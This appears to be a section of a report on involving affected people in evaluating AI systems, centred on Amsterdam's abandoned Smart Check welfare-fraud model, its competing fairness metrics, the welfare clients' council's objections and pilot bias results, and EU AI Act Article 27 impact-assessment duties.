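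The city had reason to be careful after a national scandal over an algorithm for childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam chose a model whose reasoning people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

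#### How the city defined success and fairness

The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them ending in a rejection. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than caseworkers. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

"Avoiding bias" could mean several things. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit using city data, reports results for the first version of the model under four definitions.

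| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

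This is a reasonable choice, but it conflicts with the fourth measure. Let p be the share of a group's applications that warrant investigation. The third measure equals the fourth multiplied by (1 − p). In these data, 1 − p was about 0.53 for Dutch applicants and 0.40 for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had met its standard exactly, with the model wrongly flagging 15% of each group, a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 28% chance of being flagged (0.15/0.53), and a similar non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance (0.15/0.40). The non-Dutch applicant could fairly object that the model was still biased. The values of p came from investigators' judgements, which may also have been biased.

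#### What the welfare clients' council objected to

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, about two years after design work began. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises its objections:

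- Variables such as year of birth would make the model discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would have to process the data of about 33 applicants for each fraudulent application, even if the model caught every one. A better model could reduce needless investigations but would not change that ratio.

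The city removed age and some other variables, then continued with the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have backed it and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. But some members had supported welfare recipients for decades, and their distrust was partly based on experience.

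The council was asked for its views and had a small influence on the design, but it could not stop the model. Its objection to disproportionate use of data never became a success criterion.

#### The tests and the pilot

In 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year of past applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city had also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

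To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had warranted investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. In further tests, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared.

The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in mid-2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Part of the problem was probably the threshold for flagging. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7%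 of beneficiaries, so a threshold that suited the training data would flag too many people in practice. A higher threshold could have fixed this, but the threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction.

openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The audit is more convincing on performance because it includes results from the city's own data and explains what went wrong. The two accounts agree that the city could not show that the model was fair.

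Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that correcting for nationality had widened this gap. The city had not tested for bias against parents. Earlier Dutch welfare systems had used parenthood as a risk factor, so a council of welfare recipients might well have suggested this test if it had a role in choosing them.

#### Why the city stopped

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The elected city council agreed the following April. The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

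openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role". That seems generous. The welfare clients' advice led the city to remove variables, but the project continued for 20 months after they had asked it to stop, and a poor pilot ended it. The Participation Council itself ceased to exist in 2024.

The process was still unfair after the city stopped the model, because it returned to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always said the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate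 who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. No test of Smart Check could have answered his question, because it was about which task to automate.

### Objections to participation

Participants may not represent the people affected. Amsterdam's 15 council members spoke for about 35,000 welfare recipients, and STELA's 12 women could not speak for all American women. How much this matters depends on why the evaluator involved them. If one welfare recipient points out that the model penalises people who move house often, the evaluator can check this whether or not she is typical. But if a panel decides how many needless investigations are acceptable, its members need some basis for speaking for others. It may work best to have a small group of experienced people identify harms and a fairly chosen panel help weigh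 them.

Participation also takes time and can be painful. WinoQueer's respondents, for example, had to recall how stereotypes had hurt them. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) warns that participation can become exploitative without payment or a lasting relationship, and recommends paying people. STELA paid each participant $150, or $6,600 in total, which is little for a large company. But fair payment doesn't ensure that participants benefit, because a company can still use their advice to sell a product they would rather not have.

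Organisations have a reason to consult people only for show, because they can cite a meeting as evidence of support whatever participants said. The best protection is to agree in advance which decisions are still open and to publish the advice with a reply to each point. In Amsterdam, the participants' advice to stop could also have required the city council to vote before the pilot. That would not have given fifteen unelected people a veto over an elected government, which they arguably should not have. Instead, the council learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was due to begin, and one member felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it.

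Disagreement is harder to deal with. Suppose half of a group rates a chatbot's answer 1 out of 7 and the other half rates it 7. The average is 4, which nobody chose, and an evaluator who reports only the average hides the split. *Envisioning Communities* recommends moderated discussion to find an "overlapping consensus", a core of decisions that everyone can reasonably accept. This may work for a rule such as citing sources, which all four STELA communities wanted, but discussion won't resolve every disagreement.

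For questions with no single defensible answer, *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, in which developers connect a general model to several small models that represent different communities. A chatbot can answer such questions differently for different people, but a welfare office needs one rule for everyone. In that case, the evaluator can report how each group would judge the system and leave the choice to someone the public can hold responsible.

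Participants can also be wrong. Bergman and colleagues note that people do not always hold the most ethical preferences, and that a community's rules may conflict with human rights. They accept that experts may sometimes have to overrule participants. Overruling them is reasonable where a rule would harm a third party, but a developer who does it whenever participants' views are inconvenient is back to consulting them for show.

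### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, with an exception for systems in critical infrastructure. It also covers organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

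As adopted in 2024, the article requires an organisation to state which groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer. The organisation must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. The article does not require consultation with the people affected, so an organisation can comply by describing welfare recipients accurately without speaking to any of them. The Act's preamble says only that organisations could involve representatives of the affected groups where appropriate.

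Organisations must send the results to a supervisory authority, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The European Commission planned to issue guidelines with this template during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Danish Institute for Human Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) have published their own guide, meant to make the assessments more than a formality, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

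The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, postponed it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex. These include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the duty would probably cover a system like Smart Check.

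Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry for Smart Check, lists a human rights assessment and a data protection assessment among the checks the city relied on. The city also heard the welfare clients' objections and still ran the pilot.
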